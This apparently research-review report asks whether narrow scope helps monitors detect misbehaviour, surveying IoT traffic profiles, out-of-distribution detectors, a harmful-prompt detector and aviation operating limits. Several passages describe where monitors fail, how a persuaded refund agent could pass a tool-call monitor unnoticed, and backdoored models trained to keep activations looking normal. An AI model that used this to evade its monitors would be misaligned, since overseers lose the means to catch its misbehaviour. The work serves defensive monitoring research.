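A narrow purpose made narrow behavior possible, but the engineers still had to design for it. The behavior also changed over time. When Hamza and colleagues compared traffic from 2016 with profiles made in 2018, 16 of 24 devices had changed the servers or ports they used. Such a change in what counts as normal is called *drift*, and here it came mostly from software updates. Treating all addresses under one company's domain as equivalent made most of the old traffic match the profiles, but it also loosened the matching rule.

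*From Source Code to Network Profile* (Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues, 2026) reports that few manufacturers publish profiles, in large part because accurate ones are hard to write. Knowledge of what a device does may be spread across several teams. Generating a profile from the device's traffic can take four to six months of recording, and may still miss connections the device makes only after a failure or during an update. If the device has already been hacked when recording starts, the profile will permit the hacker's traffic too. The paper presents a tool that reads the device's source code instead. The tool recovered the expected profile in a test on three common Linux networking programs, but the test did not cover a range of real devices.

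### Attacks that obey the profile

The 2019 experiments show that a profile can work well for detecting attacks that make a device act outside its normal function. The researchers infected one of their own devices with Mirai, malicious software that adds devices to a network used for attacks. The device began to scan 30 internet addresses per second, and a score of how well its current traffic matched its profile fell to zero. When the researchers instead flooded devices with connection requests or impersonated another machine on the local network, the devices used no new kinds of connection and the score did not change.

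In a 2023 study, Hamza and colleagues focused on attacks of this second type. A MUD profile permits or forbids a connection but doesn't limit the amount of traffic, so an attacker can use permitted connections to overwhelm a device or to make it overwhelm another target. The researchers designed 40 types of attack that stayed within the profiles. Snort, a widely used program that looks for known attacks, recognized two of them. The testbed also attracted real attackers. The profiles exposed 31 outside addresses that should not have been contacting the devices, and Snort flagged 14 of these.

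Hamza and colleagues added anomaly detection to catch the attacks that stayed within the profiles. For each of ten devices, they used 15,000 minutes (a little over ten days) of clean traffic to learn the normal volume on every permitted connection. They then launched 200 ten-minute attacks at rates from 1 to 100 packets per second, along with some spread across many addresses or ports. Two stages of monitoring flagged 89.7% of the minutes under attack and 5.1% of the normal ones. A third stage, which inspects individual packets after the first two raise an alarm, lowered the false-positive rate to 1.2% and the detection rate to 85.0%. The monitor detected every attack before it ended.

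A rate of 1.2% still means about 17 falsely flagged minutes per device per day. That might be tolerable in a house with one smart plug, but a campus with a thousand devices would need a lower rate.

Hamza and colleagues also tried a crude monitor that saw only the total number of packets and bytes for each device. Six devices have results for both monitors:

| Device | Crude monitor: detected | Crude monitor: false positives | Full monitor: detected | Full monitor: false positives |
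|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP-Link smart plug | 95% | 0.6% | 93% | 0.2% |
| WeMo motion sensor | 74% | 3.3% | 92% | 2.6% |
| Samsung camera | 68% | 2.3% | 86% | 0.6% |
| Netatmo camera | 0% | 0.1% | 79% | 0.7% |
| Amazon Echo | 15% | 3.3% | 82% | 1.0% |
| Chromecast (video streaming) | 33% | 3.4% | 68% | 5.0% |

This is close to a direct test of the thesis, because each monitor watched devices of different breadth. Both monitors did well on the smart plug, which does very little. On the Echo, which does much more, the crude monitor missed most of the attacks. But the pattern was not consistent. The crude monitor caught no attacks on the Netatmo camera, and the full monitor raised fewer false alarms on the Echo than on a motion sensor. The devices also faced different mixes of attacks, so some of the variation may be unrelated to breadth.

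The full monitor had a profile of the connections each device was supposed to use, so it could learn a separate norm for each connection. This seems to have helped most on the devices where total traffic was uninformative. The profile can't explain the whole gap between the monitors, though, because the full monitor also had other advantages, including more detailed statistics.

Monitors also needed training data that covered the full range of normal behavior. For the Samsung camera, accuracy was below 50% after two days of training and 96% after three, because the third day contained normal behavior that the first two lacked. Even copies of a single-purpose device can differ enough that a monitor trained on one performs poorly on another. In a separate test on 45 cameras of the same make on a university campus, models built from one camera's traffic were right between 32% and 53% of the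 time. Pooling data from all the cameras raised this to 98.9%.

### Factory networks

Industrial control systems should be the easiest case, because the central computer in a factory or power station typically requests the same readings from its controllers in the same order, over and over. *Automatic Construction of Statechart-Based Anomaly Detection Models for Multi-Threaded Industrial Control Systems* (2016) describes earlier work that modeled this traffic as a *finite automaton*, a diagram with a fixed number of states and a list of permitted moves between them. If the cycle is "read temperature, read pressure, set valve", the automaton has three states, and a second "set valve" in a row raises an alarm because it is not a permitted move.

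This works poorly when several cycles share a connection. If one cycle has 10 messages, another has 12, and each runs at its own pace, a single automaton needs 120 states to track the position in both. A third cycle of 10 messages raises the number to 1,200. Many of these combinations will be missing from any short recording. According to the 2016 paper, automata built from mixed traffic are typically very large and have a high false-alarm rate. Its solution is a *statechart*, a kind of diagram that can hold several small automata side by side.

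The comparison between simple and mixed industrial traffic suggests that how broad a system looks depends partly on how the monitor sorts its log. Three regular jobs look irregular when their messages are mixed together and regular again when the monitor can separate them. Because both kinds of traffic were industrial, the comparison doesn't measure how much better a monitor does in a factory than in an office. If the sessions of the shop's general assistant carried reliable labels such as "refund" or "contract", a monitor might be able to learn a separate norm for each, which would remove some of the refund agent's advantage. The difficulty would be getting labels that the assistant or its users couldn't falsify.

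### From devices to agents

Tool calls resemble system calls. The refund agent can change the shop's records only through its tools, just as sendmail could touch a file only through the operating system, and both leave a log made up of a small set of distinct calls. The method of Forrest and colleagues would work on the agent's log with almost no changes. A list of the tools and destinations an agent may use would work like a MUD file.

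The reasons to expect these methods to work are weaker for agents. Forrest and colleagues expected normal sequences to be consistent because most program code is static, with system calls at fixed places in it. A language model chooses each tool call afresh, and the customer's messages influence the choice. Forrest and colleagues also expected intruders to leave traces, because an intruder usually had to force the program into an unusual error or replace its code, and then start a new process. Someone who persuades the refund agent to make a wrongful refund does none of this, so the software stays intact and the tool calls may come in their usual order.

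Users cannot persuade a thermostat to do a different job, so if it starts contacting unfamiliar servers, its manufacturer has probably updated it or somebody has broken in. The refund agent may start writing code because a customer asked it to. Unusual behavior is therefore weaker evidence of an attack on the agent than on the thermostat. The agent's possible actions are also harder to list in advance. Lotto and colleagues could search a program's source code for the connections it can make, but nobody can work out from a language model's parameters everything a customer might persuade it to write.

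This difference affects enforced limits less than learned norms. On a network that enforces MUD profiles, a device infected with Mirai can't reach the addresses it tries to scan, whatever its new software does. Removing the refund agent's other tools works the same way. But the agent needs its return tool, so these limits can't stop it from issuing wrongful refunds, just as MUD profiles couldn't stop the floods of permitted traffic that Hamza and colleagues faced.

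## Does detection of unfamiliar inputs work better when the intended domain is small?

The refund agent's tool log consists of a few distinct calls, but a customer can type anything into the chat. Nobody can list every normal message, so a monitor that reads the chat needs a score for how unfamiliar each message is. Researchers have developed many such scores, and a few experiments have varied the size of the normal domain while keeping the detector the same. These experiments come closer than most of the security record to the comparison needed to make the case for narrow scope. However, they measure how well detectors recognize unfamiliar inputs, which may not involve misbehavior.

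### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

The cheapest detector relies on a *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. The classifier computes a raw score *f* for each class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1. The detector keeps only the largest, the *maximum softmax probability*:

score = max over classes *i* of e^(*f*ᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(*f*ⱼ)

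Suppose the shop sorts messages into returns, exchanges and delivery questions. A message with probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3% scores 0.90, and one with 40%, 35% and 25% scores 0.40. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector flags the second message. This method needs no extra training, but it misses unfamiliar messages that the classifier labels with high confidence.

Other detectors use the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers by which a neural network represents an input internally. *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a new input's activations *x* lie from the average *μ* of normal ones, taking into account how much normal ones vary in each direction:

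distance² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records that variation. If normal inputs typically vary by 10 units on one feature and by 1 unit on another, a gap of 5 units is unremarkable on the first and very large on the second. Ordinary distance treats the two gaps as equal, which can make detection much less accurate. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Ordinary distance from the average gave an AUROC of 0.73, and Mahalanobis distance gave 0.94.

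A *nearest-neighbor* detector measures an input's distance to the closest normal examples instead of to their average. It can therefore handle normal data that form separate clusters, such as questions about returns and questions about delivery. But it needs examples from every cluster, which in theory are easier to collect when the domain is small.

The *likelihood ratio* compares two language models. One is a general base model, and the other is a copy that developers have trained further, or *fine-tuned*, on in-scope text. Each gives the message a probability, and the detector subtracts the logarithms:

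score = log *p*(message | fine-tuned model) − log *p*(message | base model)

Suppose a long complaint about a return has a log-probability of −80 under the fine-tuned model and −95 under the base model, while a short chemistry question has −37 and −35. The chemistry question looks more normal under the fine-tuned model alone, mainly because it is short. Subtracting the base model's log-probability from the fine-tuned model's gives the log of the likelihood ratio, which is +15 for the complaint and −2 for the question, so the ratio correctly ranks the complaint as more normal. Le Lan and Dinh recommended comparing normal data with a stated guess about anomalies, which the base model provides here. Ganguly and colleagues object that running two models takes a lot of computation and that the method assumes the base model covers every kind of anomaly.

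### From 50 classes to 1,000

In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) ran the most direct test of domain width. They drew between 50 and 1,000 classes at random from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and trained the same kind of network on 700 pictures from each class. They then used the maximum softmax probability to detect unfamiliar pictures, which showed plants, scenery and textures that were not among ImageNet's classes.

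The detection threshold let 95% of normal pictures pass, so FPR95 here is the percentage of unfamiliar pictures that the detector missed. On average, it rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000.

The effect is large, but fifty random classes are not a narrow subject. They might include a teapot, a shark and a church, whereas a refund agent's requests all resemble one another. Part of the rise may also come from the score itself. If a network must choose among dozens of similar dog breeds, it may split its probability between them even for a normal dog. The threshold then has to be lower to accept normal dogs, which also lets more unfamiliar pictures through.

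Huang and Li gave a similar explanation, that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar pictures grows more complex with each added class, and they designed a detector to simplify it. They sorted the 1,000 classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and added a class called "others" to each group. A picture of a dog should get a low "others" probability in the animal group and a high one in the other seven. An unfamiliar picture should get a high "others" probability in all eight groups, so the detector uses the lowest of the eight to judge whether a picture is unfamiliar. Training needs no pictures from outside the 1,000 classes, because pictures of dogs, for example, already serve as "others" for the plant group.

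At 1,000 classes, the grouped detector missed 40% of the unfamiliar pictures, compared with 77% for the maximum softmax probability and 82% for Mahalanobis distance. Grouping therefore recovered roughly three-fifths of the performance lost to the extra classes. The grouped detector's performance was also more stable as the number of classes grew. The share of pictures it missed ranged from 9% for plants to 60% for textures.

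Structure can thus replace some of the benefit of narrowness, as it did for the mixed industrial traffic.

### Newer tests with language models

Later tests on chat requests mostly match the ImageNet result. In these tests, a language model is given a list of *intents*, the things a user might want, and must match each request to one of them or mark it as out of scope. *Beyond the Known* (2024) gave ChatGPT lists of banking intents. ChatGPT detected out-of-scope requests best with five intents, and the share it caught fell sharply as the list grew. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), a shorter list improved out-of-scope detection for every large language model tested. These models are old, and detection may decline less with longer lists in newer ones.

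*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) tested the effect of the number of intents separately from the breadth of each intent, which the experimenters increased by merging up to five related ones. Adding intents lowered the models' accuracy on in-scope requests and lowered their AUROC for out-of-scope ones even more. Broader intents made little difference to in-scope accuracy.

This suggests that the length of the list may matter as well as the variety of the requests, because each extra label is one more that an off-topic request could plausibly match. If so, an operator could recover some of the loss by giving the model one broad description of the job instead of fifty separate labels.

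Some of the apparent evidence that detection works better in small domains comes partly from how detectors are scored. *DROID* (2025) reports that, in one setting on a set of 77 banking intents, the F1 score for recognizing unknown intents fell from 94.5% to 85.8% as the share of known intents rose from 25% to 75%. F1 combines the share of unknown requests that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, so it depends on how common unknown requests are. If requests are spread evenly over the intents, a useless detector that flags every request has an F1 of 86% when a quarter of the intents are known and 40% when three-quarters are. The fall in DROID's score therefore doesn't show that the detector got worse.

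*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) found no clear effect in brain–computer interfaces, which infer from brain signals which movement a person is imagining. It compared models trained on two classes of movement with models trained on three. On one dataset, detection seemed easier with two classes, but the difference was statistically significant for only one method. On another, three methods did significantly better with three classes, and a third dataset showed no significant differences. A change from three classes to two is tiny compared with one from 1,000 to 50, so this result is mainly evidence that small reductions in scope don't always help.

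### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

For a network trained on 50 classes of photograph, the training set defines what is unfamiliar. Language models, however, are trained on so much of the web that almost any request resembles something in their training data. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) point out in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar has become blurry for these models. The refund agent's model was certainly trained on chemistry questions, even though they have nothing to do with refunds.

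Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided this problem by training a toy model from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes, so they could be confident that any typo was new to it. When they put a typo in every word, nearly 30% more distinct features were active inside the model than for clean text.

For commercial models, it is harder to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Typos are common on the web, but when Suresh and colleagues put typos in 5% of the words in a set of exam questions, the accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91% to 86%. A monitor that flagged typos would detect a real risk of error, but it would also flag badly typed refund requests that a refund agent is meant to handle.

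When an agent has a stated scope, that scope can determine which requests count as unfamiliar, regardless of what the model read in training. Shaheen and Mendelson define the problem as deciding whether a request belongs to a given agent, and they take the requests the agent should handle as the normal distribution. For a refund agent, the operator can collect refund requests and treat everything unlike them as out of scope. A general assistant has no comparable boundary, except perhaps the one between harmless and harmful requests.

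The detector still has to learn which differences matter. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested 54 image models and found that larger models and more training data did not solve this problem. Even with a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the best detector made many errors. Some occurred because familiar and unfamiliar images had the same features, and others because the detector responded to irrelevant features. Using the right answers to select the relevant features recovered much of the lost performance for Mahalanobis distance, one of the detection methods. An operator with a narrow scope may be better able to say which features are relevant, but a written job description doesn't directly identify those features in the model's activations.

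### Following a request through the layers

Shaheen and Mendelson built a detector that learns a scope from in-scope text, without examples of off-topic requests or changes to the language model. They tested it on the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 language model.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces new activations for every word or word fragment. The activations are hard to interpret because each number usually reflects a mixture of ideas. The detector therefore passes them through a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few *features* from a long list. This detector's list has about 16,000 features per layer, and many correspond to something a person would recognize, such as "terms related to business acquisitions".

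For each layer, the detector averages the features over the whole text and discards those that are common in all kinds of text. It then keeps the ten strongest and ignores their exact strength. This reduces the text to a sequence of short lists, one for each layer.

Next, the detector counts transitions in the in-scope examples. For a feature *i* in one layer and a feature *j* in the next, it estimates

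*p*(*j* | *i*) = (times *i* and *j* occurred together + *α*) ÷ (all pairs that began with *i* + *α* × number of features)

The small constant *α* stops pairs that never occurred from having a probability of zero. Suppose a "returned goods" feature began 1,000 pairs, and 80 of them ended in a "payment" feature. Leaving *α* aside, the pair has a probability of 8% and a score of −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. A pair that occurred once in 1,000 scores 6.9. The anomaly score is the average over all pairs of active features and all layers, so a text scores high if the model's features activate in an order that is rare for in-scope text.

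This is a *Markov* model, meaning it predicts each layer only from the one before. A simpler version that only checked whether a text's features had appeared in in-scope examples had an average AUROC of 0.84. Checking pairs from adjacent layers raised it to 0.92, and checking triples brought no further gain. Two more elaborate sequence models did no better than the Markov model.

### Near and far

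Researchers call unfamiliar inputs *far* if they differ from normal ones in both subject and style, and *near* if they look like normal ones and differ only in meaning. For the far test, Shaheen and Mendelson used posts from online discussion groups as the in-scope text, and movie reviews and datasets for testing logical inference as the out-of-scope text. Their detector had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, while the likelihood ratio stayed above 0.99 throughout.

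These results say little about the refund agent. Its off-topic requests come from the same customers and through the same chat box as the legitimate ones, so a detector can't rely on differences in format. The near tests are more relevant because both kinds of text come from one dataset. The table gives the AUROC for the smaller and the larger Gemma model:

| In-scope text | Layer transitions, 2B / 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B / 9B |
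|---|---|---|
| AG News: one of four news categories (average) | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| SNIPS: 5 intents for a voice assistant | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.97 / 0.98 |
| ROSTD: 13 classes of request | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.95 |
| CLINC150: 150 intents | 0.74 / 0.84 | 0.87 / 0.85 |

The layer method did worst on CLINC150, whose 150 intents range from banking to mechanical instructions. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to the sparse autoencoder's features, which are coarser than the intents. Many different requests activate the same broad features and follow similar paths through the layers, so the detector can't separate in-scope requests from those just outside the scope. The larger model did better, which suggests that richer representations reduce the problem but do not remove it.

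That is probably not the whole explanation. The likelihood ratio doesn't use these features, and it also did worse on CLINC150 than on SNIPS or ROSTD. Breadth could account for both results, because an agent with 150 jobs has so many kinds of normal text that few requests look unusual. But the datasets differ in other ways too, so a proper test would remove intents from CLINC150 a few at a time while keeping the out-of-scope requests the same.

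A small scope can still have an unclear boundary, as AG News shows. When business news was in scope, the science and technology articles that the detector most confidently accepted were mostly about earnings and markets, including one on Intel's higher profits. When science and technology news was in scope, it accepted business articles about software and wireless networks. These count as errors, but a human editor might have filed the articles the same way. For the refund agent, a chemistry question would be easy to classify, but a request to repair a kettle under warranty, or to exchange it for another color, would be harder unless the shop had specified whether such requests are in scope.

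In image recognition, unfamiliar inputs are also easier to detect when they are further from the familiar ones. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.80 for pictures whose subjects clearly differed from the familiar ones, and 0.68 for the full collection, which also contained closer cases. Some of those closer cases had doubtful labels, so the true gap may be smaller.

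### A broad detector with high scores

Ganguly and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the need for a small domain. Their detector, T3, is trained on about 40,000 harmless prompts on a wide range of subjects, with no harmful examples, and treats harmful prompts as unfamiliar. If one such detector works in every domain, an operator has less reason to narrow the system's domain.

T3 uses three *embedding models*, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. With each model, it calculates four measures of where a new prompt lies relative to the safe examples. One is whether the prompt falls within the neighborhood of any safe example, and another is how many safe examples fall within the prompt's neighborhood. T3 then fits a statistical model to learn which combinations of these 12 numbers are typical of safe prompts.

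Training on only 1,000 safe prompts gave an AUROC of about 0.90, although the theory discussed earlier suggests that a broad domain should need a long log. That theory concerns worst-case guarantees, and real prompts seem to be easier.

Ganguly and colleagues then applied the same detector, without retraining it, to harmful prompts from five specialized fields. The AUROC exceeded 0.99 in three of them. However, the harmful prompts came from a benchmark called PolyGuard, while the safe prompts came from the general collections that T3 had learned from. The test therefore compared harmful requests about code, for example, with harmless requests on general topics, so a detector that only recognized PolyGuard's style or subject matter would also have scored well. The test did not measure how many harmless coding requests T3 would flag.

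In two other experiments, the safe and harmful texts came from the same source. The ranges cover the two versions of T3:

| Safe texts | Harmful texts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| General prompts | PolyGuard: human resources | 0.997–0.998 |
| General prompts | PolyGuard: code | 0.995–0.996 |
| General prompts | PolyGuard: education | 0.991–0.994 |
| General prompts | PolyGuard: cybersecurity | 0.982–0.989 |
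| General prompts | PolyGuard: social media | 0.962–0.967 |
| OR-Bench: harmless prompts that look risky | OR-Bench: toxic prompts | 0.91–0.93 |
| hh-rlhf: answers people preferred | hh-rlhf: answers people rejected | about 0.5 |

The last row, by contrast, is an unfairly hard test. Many of the "safe" answers in hh-rlhf contain profanity, and the two answers in a pair may differ by a single word, so no detector did much better than guessing. OR-Bench is a better guide. When T3 caught 95% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, it also flagged between 22% and 25% of the harmless ones. (FPR95 here is the rate of false alarms, unlike the FPR95 for ImageNet.) Ordinary traffic would contain fewer risky-looking prompts than OR-Bench, but even a much lower rate would overwhelm an operator with false alarms if harmful requests were rare.

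Taking the safe and unsafe prompts from different sources doesn't guarantee easy detection either. On four collections of prompts that attack or try to misuse language models, T3's AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.97, even though the safe prompts again came from elsewhere. Simpler detectors sometimes did worse than chance, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.27 on one of these collections.

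T3's results also depend on which prompts are tested together. Two of its four measures use the distances between test prompts, so similar attacks in the same batch can make each other easier to detect. In a separate comparison, T3's false-positive rate was below 2% with all four measures and between 21% and 35% with only the two that don't use other test prompts. A single harmful request among thousands of ordinary ones might therefore be harder to catch than the main results suggest.

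One finding does favor narrow scope. Ganguly and colleagues found that when the normal texts were all mathematics problems and the unfamiliar ones were about subjects such as philosophy or cooking, nearly every method did extremely well, including some that had failed to detect harm. A mathematics tutor could therefore use a detector that takes little compute to filter out off-topic requests. But this comparison changes the task as well as the scope, since recognizing a recipe is easier than recognizing a harmful request. We can't infer from it whether the same detector would catch a dishonest answer to a mathematics problem.

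### Looking for unusual processing

The detectors described so far flag unusual text. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* flags outputs that a model produced in an unusual way, even if the request and the answer both seem ordinary. An operator collects a *trusted set* of examples on which the model works normally, then compares the model's internal activity on each new case with its activity on the trusted set.

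Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on models they had trained to use two methods. The models answered as well as they could when a question came with a name from one group, and used a faulty rule of thumb when the name came from the other group. The detectors were trained on easy questions with names from the first group, then had to spot the faulty method on harder questions with new names.

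An earlier version of the test used only the names "Alice" and "Bob". Detection got worse on many tasks when more names were added, so the detectors had probably relied partly on the name itself. As with PolyGuard, a detector can score well by picking up a label that happens to go with the misbehavior.

With the new names, the best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic but much less reliable on other tasks. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, the average AUROC was about 0.5 for both language models, and the best detectors reached only 0.74 and 0.76. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Each detector monitored a single simple task, so a narrow domain was not enough to make the faulty method detectable.

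*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that makes many small random changes to the model's parameters instead of comparing activations directly. After each change, the method records how well the model still predicts the answers to the trusted examples and how well it predicts its own original answer to the new case. If the two measures rise and fall together, the new case probably depends on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples. If the correlation is low, the method flags the new case.

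The new method was tested on language models with planted backdoors. In one test, the model gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.55, and the new method had 0.98. In another, the model had been trained to keep its activations looking normal when the backdoor was active. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.66, while the new method separated the cases perfectly. Across all the language-model tests, the new method's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00.

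The method is slower than a detector that reads activations once, because it runs the model many times. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using this method to check its alarms. The backdoors in these tests also produced a fixed and obvious reply. Misbehavior that arises by accident in training may share more internal mechanisms with normal work than these backdoors do.

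A narrow scope could help most with building the trusted set. An operator has to trust both each answer in the set and how the model reached it, and a shop could review a few hundred refunds more easily than a representative sample of everything its general assistant does. If a hidden trigger then made the refund agent return a stranger's order, the detector might catch it even though the tool call looked ordinary. The detector would be less likely to catch the agent returning the wrong lamp by mistake, because the agent may have misread that order while working in its usual way.

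## How do aviation, driving and medicine use defined operating limits to supervise AI?

Most of the detectors described so far learn what is normal from examples. Engineers who build cars and aircraft also define normal operation in writing, as limits on conditions such as speed, altitude and weather. They test an AI component within those limits, then monitor whether it stays within them. This is specification-based monitoring applied to a system's surroundings as well as its actions.

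### Two questions instead of one

These limits form the system's operational design domain (ODD). *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* (Torens, Gupta and colleagues) traces current definitions to SAE J3016, a standard for automated driving. The standard defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These can include the weather, the place, the time of day, and the kinds of road or traffic that must be present or absent. A manufacturer might design a car to drive itself only on divided highways, in daylight and without snow.

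Without an ODD, engineers have to ask whether the car is safe in any conditions it may meet. With one, they can ask whether it is safe inside the limits and whether anyone will notice when it leaves them. The number of failures depends on both answers:

failures = cases inside × failure rate inside + cases outside × share of exits missed × failure rate outside

In an invented example, an aircraft attempts 10,000 automatic landings. Conditions are within its limits for 8,000 of them, and one of those fails. In the other 2,000, one landing in 100 would fail, for a total of 20. If a monitor detects 90% of the cases outside the limits and a pilot then lands safely, total failures fall from 21 to 3. If it detects only half, they fall to 11. Making the aircraft perfect inside its limits would prevent just one more failure, so the monitor matters far more here. Tighter limits make the monitor even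 more important, because more landings fall outside them, and they also give the pilot more work.

A monitor can enforce a limit only if it can measure the condition. Torens and colleagues point out that a designer can easily write "cobblestone" into an ODD, but a sensor may have difficulty distinguishing cobblestone from concrete. "Light rain" must be translated into measurable quantities, such as droplet size and rainfall per hour. Numerical limits are simpler, and Torens and colleagues' software automatically turns each one into an alarm. For the refund agent, a monitor can check a database field to see whether an order is marked "delivered", but no field records whether the customer is telling the truth about a broken kettle.

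### Looking for people below an air taxi

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flight tests of these ideas at the German Aerospace Center. The tests used a drone in place of an air taxi and mannequins in place of people. A neural network checked images from the drone's downward-facing camera for people on the landing pad, and the drone was not to start landing if anyone was there.

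The team set one group of limits for the aircraft and a tighter group for the neural network, based on its training pictures and their own engineering judgment:

| Condition | Aircraft | Person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0–100 m | 20–50 m |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Area | The airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield |

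The aircraft can therefore be flying normally while its person detector is outside its operating limits. This happens in the last 20 meters of every landing, so the detector can't be relied on to spot someone who walks onto the pad then.

Four sub-monitors check the detector's limits:

- The height monitor takes the satellite-navigation altitude and subtracts the height of the terrain on a map. People look too small from high up and too large from close by.
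- The speed monitor guards against motion blur.
- The angle monitor follows the tilt of the aircraft, because the camera is fixed to it and people look different from the side.
- The area monitor keeps the aircraft over the kind of ground the network knows. A network trained on people standing in fields may do badly in a city.

A related check used a virtual tube around the drone's planned route and timed its flight between waypoints. The check recorded that the drone reached one waypoint late and stopped short of the last.

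None of these checks looks at the picture, so a dirty lens would escape them all. A separate monitor therefore measures each picture's brightness, its color saturation, the share of its pixels that lie on sharp edges, and its *entropy*, which stands in for contrast:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*)

Here *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels with gray shade *i*, out of 256. A picture in a single shade has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all the shades equally has an entropy of 8. The monitor can apply a fixed limit to each measure, or use the Mahalanobis distance to compare all four measures at once with those of the training pictures. With a stricter cutoff, the network should do better on the pictures that remain, but the pilot will be without a working detector more often.

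A software switch accepts the network's answer only if both the flight conditions and the picture pass their checks. Otherwise a warning light comes on, and a counter shows the pilot how many pictures have failed recently. The pilot always sees the live picture and can judge it without the network. In the full design, an exit from the operating limits also disables automatic landing and hands control to the pilot. Torens and colleagues had not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot, so no exit in the tests changed the flight.

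They flew twelve times in October 2022, took 6,993 pictures and labeled a random 587 by hand. Across all flights, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. In pictures taken within the limits, it found 87%, and 96% of its detections were correct. The overall figures include those pictures, so the figures for pictures taken outside the limits must have been even lower. But on six flights they broke a limit on purpose, for example by flying at 80 meters or tilting the camera 45 degrees. Ordinary flights would leave the limits less often, so filtering out the pictures taken outside them would improve the overall figures less.

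To imitate a faulty camera, the team stuck three layers of clear tape over the lens on the last flight. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge score never rose above 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it. Any cutoff between those values would have caught the fault without false alarms. The test covered only one kind of damage, and detecting it depended on including the edge score.

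In these tests, the network worked better inside the limits than outside them. Safety inside the limits is less certain, because the network still missed about one mannequin in eight there. The aircraft can hover and check up to 15 pictures a second, which gives it more chances to detect someone, but a person who blends into the concrete may be hard to see in every picture. The team did not report how many correct answers the monitors would have discarded.

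### Conditions missing from the list

A monitor that checks written limits can detect that a system has left its intended operating conditions only along the dimensions someone thought to include. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI component for takeoff. Its specification covers speeds up to Mach 0.4, or four-tenths of the speed of sound, and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so the designers either meant to exclude them or forgot a requirement.

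That mistake would at least set off alarms, and the designers could then raise the limit. The opposite mistake is harder to discover. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that satisfy every written limit but would fall outside the ODD if the designers had listed one more condition. Such data trigger no alarm because the monitor checks only the written limits. A data error, such as a mix-up of units, can also produce a value that looks normal.

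The refund agent would have the same gap if its written limits left out who placed the order. A small job makes the limits easier to write and review, but it doesn't guarantee that they are complete.

### Learning the limits from failures

Engineers can also work out the limits from the system's failures. Suppose a camera and a neural network keep a car in its lane. In a simulator, the engineers record what a monitor could observe on each drive, such as speed and light, and whether the car later left its lane. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that uses a sequence of recent observations to predict whether the car is about to enter conditions it can't handle.

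The engineers then look for *counterexamples*, such as drives on which the rule predicts no trouble but the car leaves its lane. The algorithm adds them to its data and learns a new rule. The engineers repeat this until tests on fresh drives find acceptably few disagreements between the rule and the car's behavior. They don't need to know how the neural network works, since they only use its inputs and outputs.

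An ODD learned this way consists of the conditions in which the component is safe to use, which may differ from those its designers intended. The car might manage heavy rain at low speed but fail in light rain at dusk, a combination that separate limits on rain and light would miss. A prediction also gives a driver or a backup system time to react. But the method can find only the dangers that the simulator reproduces, so a rule learned on simulated roads that never have ice can't be trusted on ice. The monitor can also use only what its sensors measure.

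### What detection adds to a safety case

In regulated industries, a developer often has to produce a *safety case*, a documented, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument holds only within the system's operational design domain. In their October 2025 survey, Hodge and colleagues describe how out-of-distribution detection can support the safety case from the system's design to its retirement.

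While developers collect training data, a detector can reveal parts of the ODD with few examples. Before release, it can help find regions where the model performs badly. In operation, it can alert a person or switch the system to a simpler fallback. A rise in alarms over months may reveal drift, and the developers may then need to revise the model, the ODD and the safety case. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable target for the detector at the start, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a given detection rate.

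However, a good detector does not make the system safe. The survey criticizes researchers who treat "familiar" as if it meant "safe". The detector's accuracy describes one component, while the safety case concerns the whole system. If the detector fails to notice that a self-driving car has left its operating limits, the danger depends on whether something else, such as a second sensor, stops the car in time. Hodge and colleagues found that most research considers only the component.

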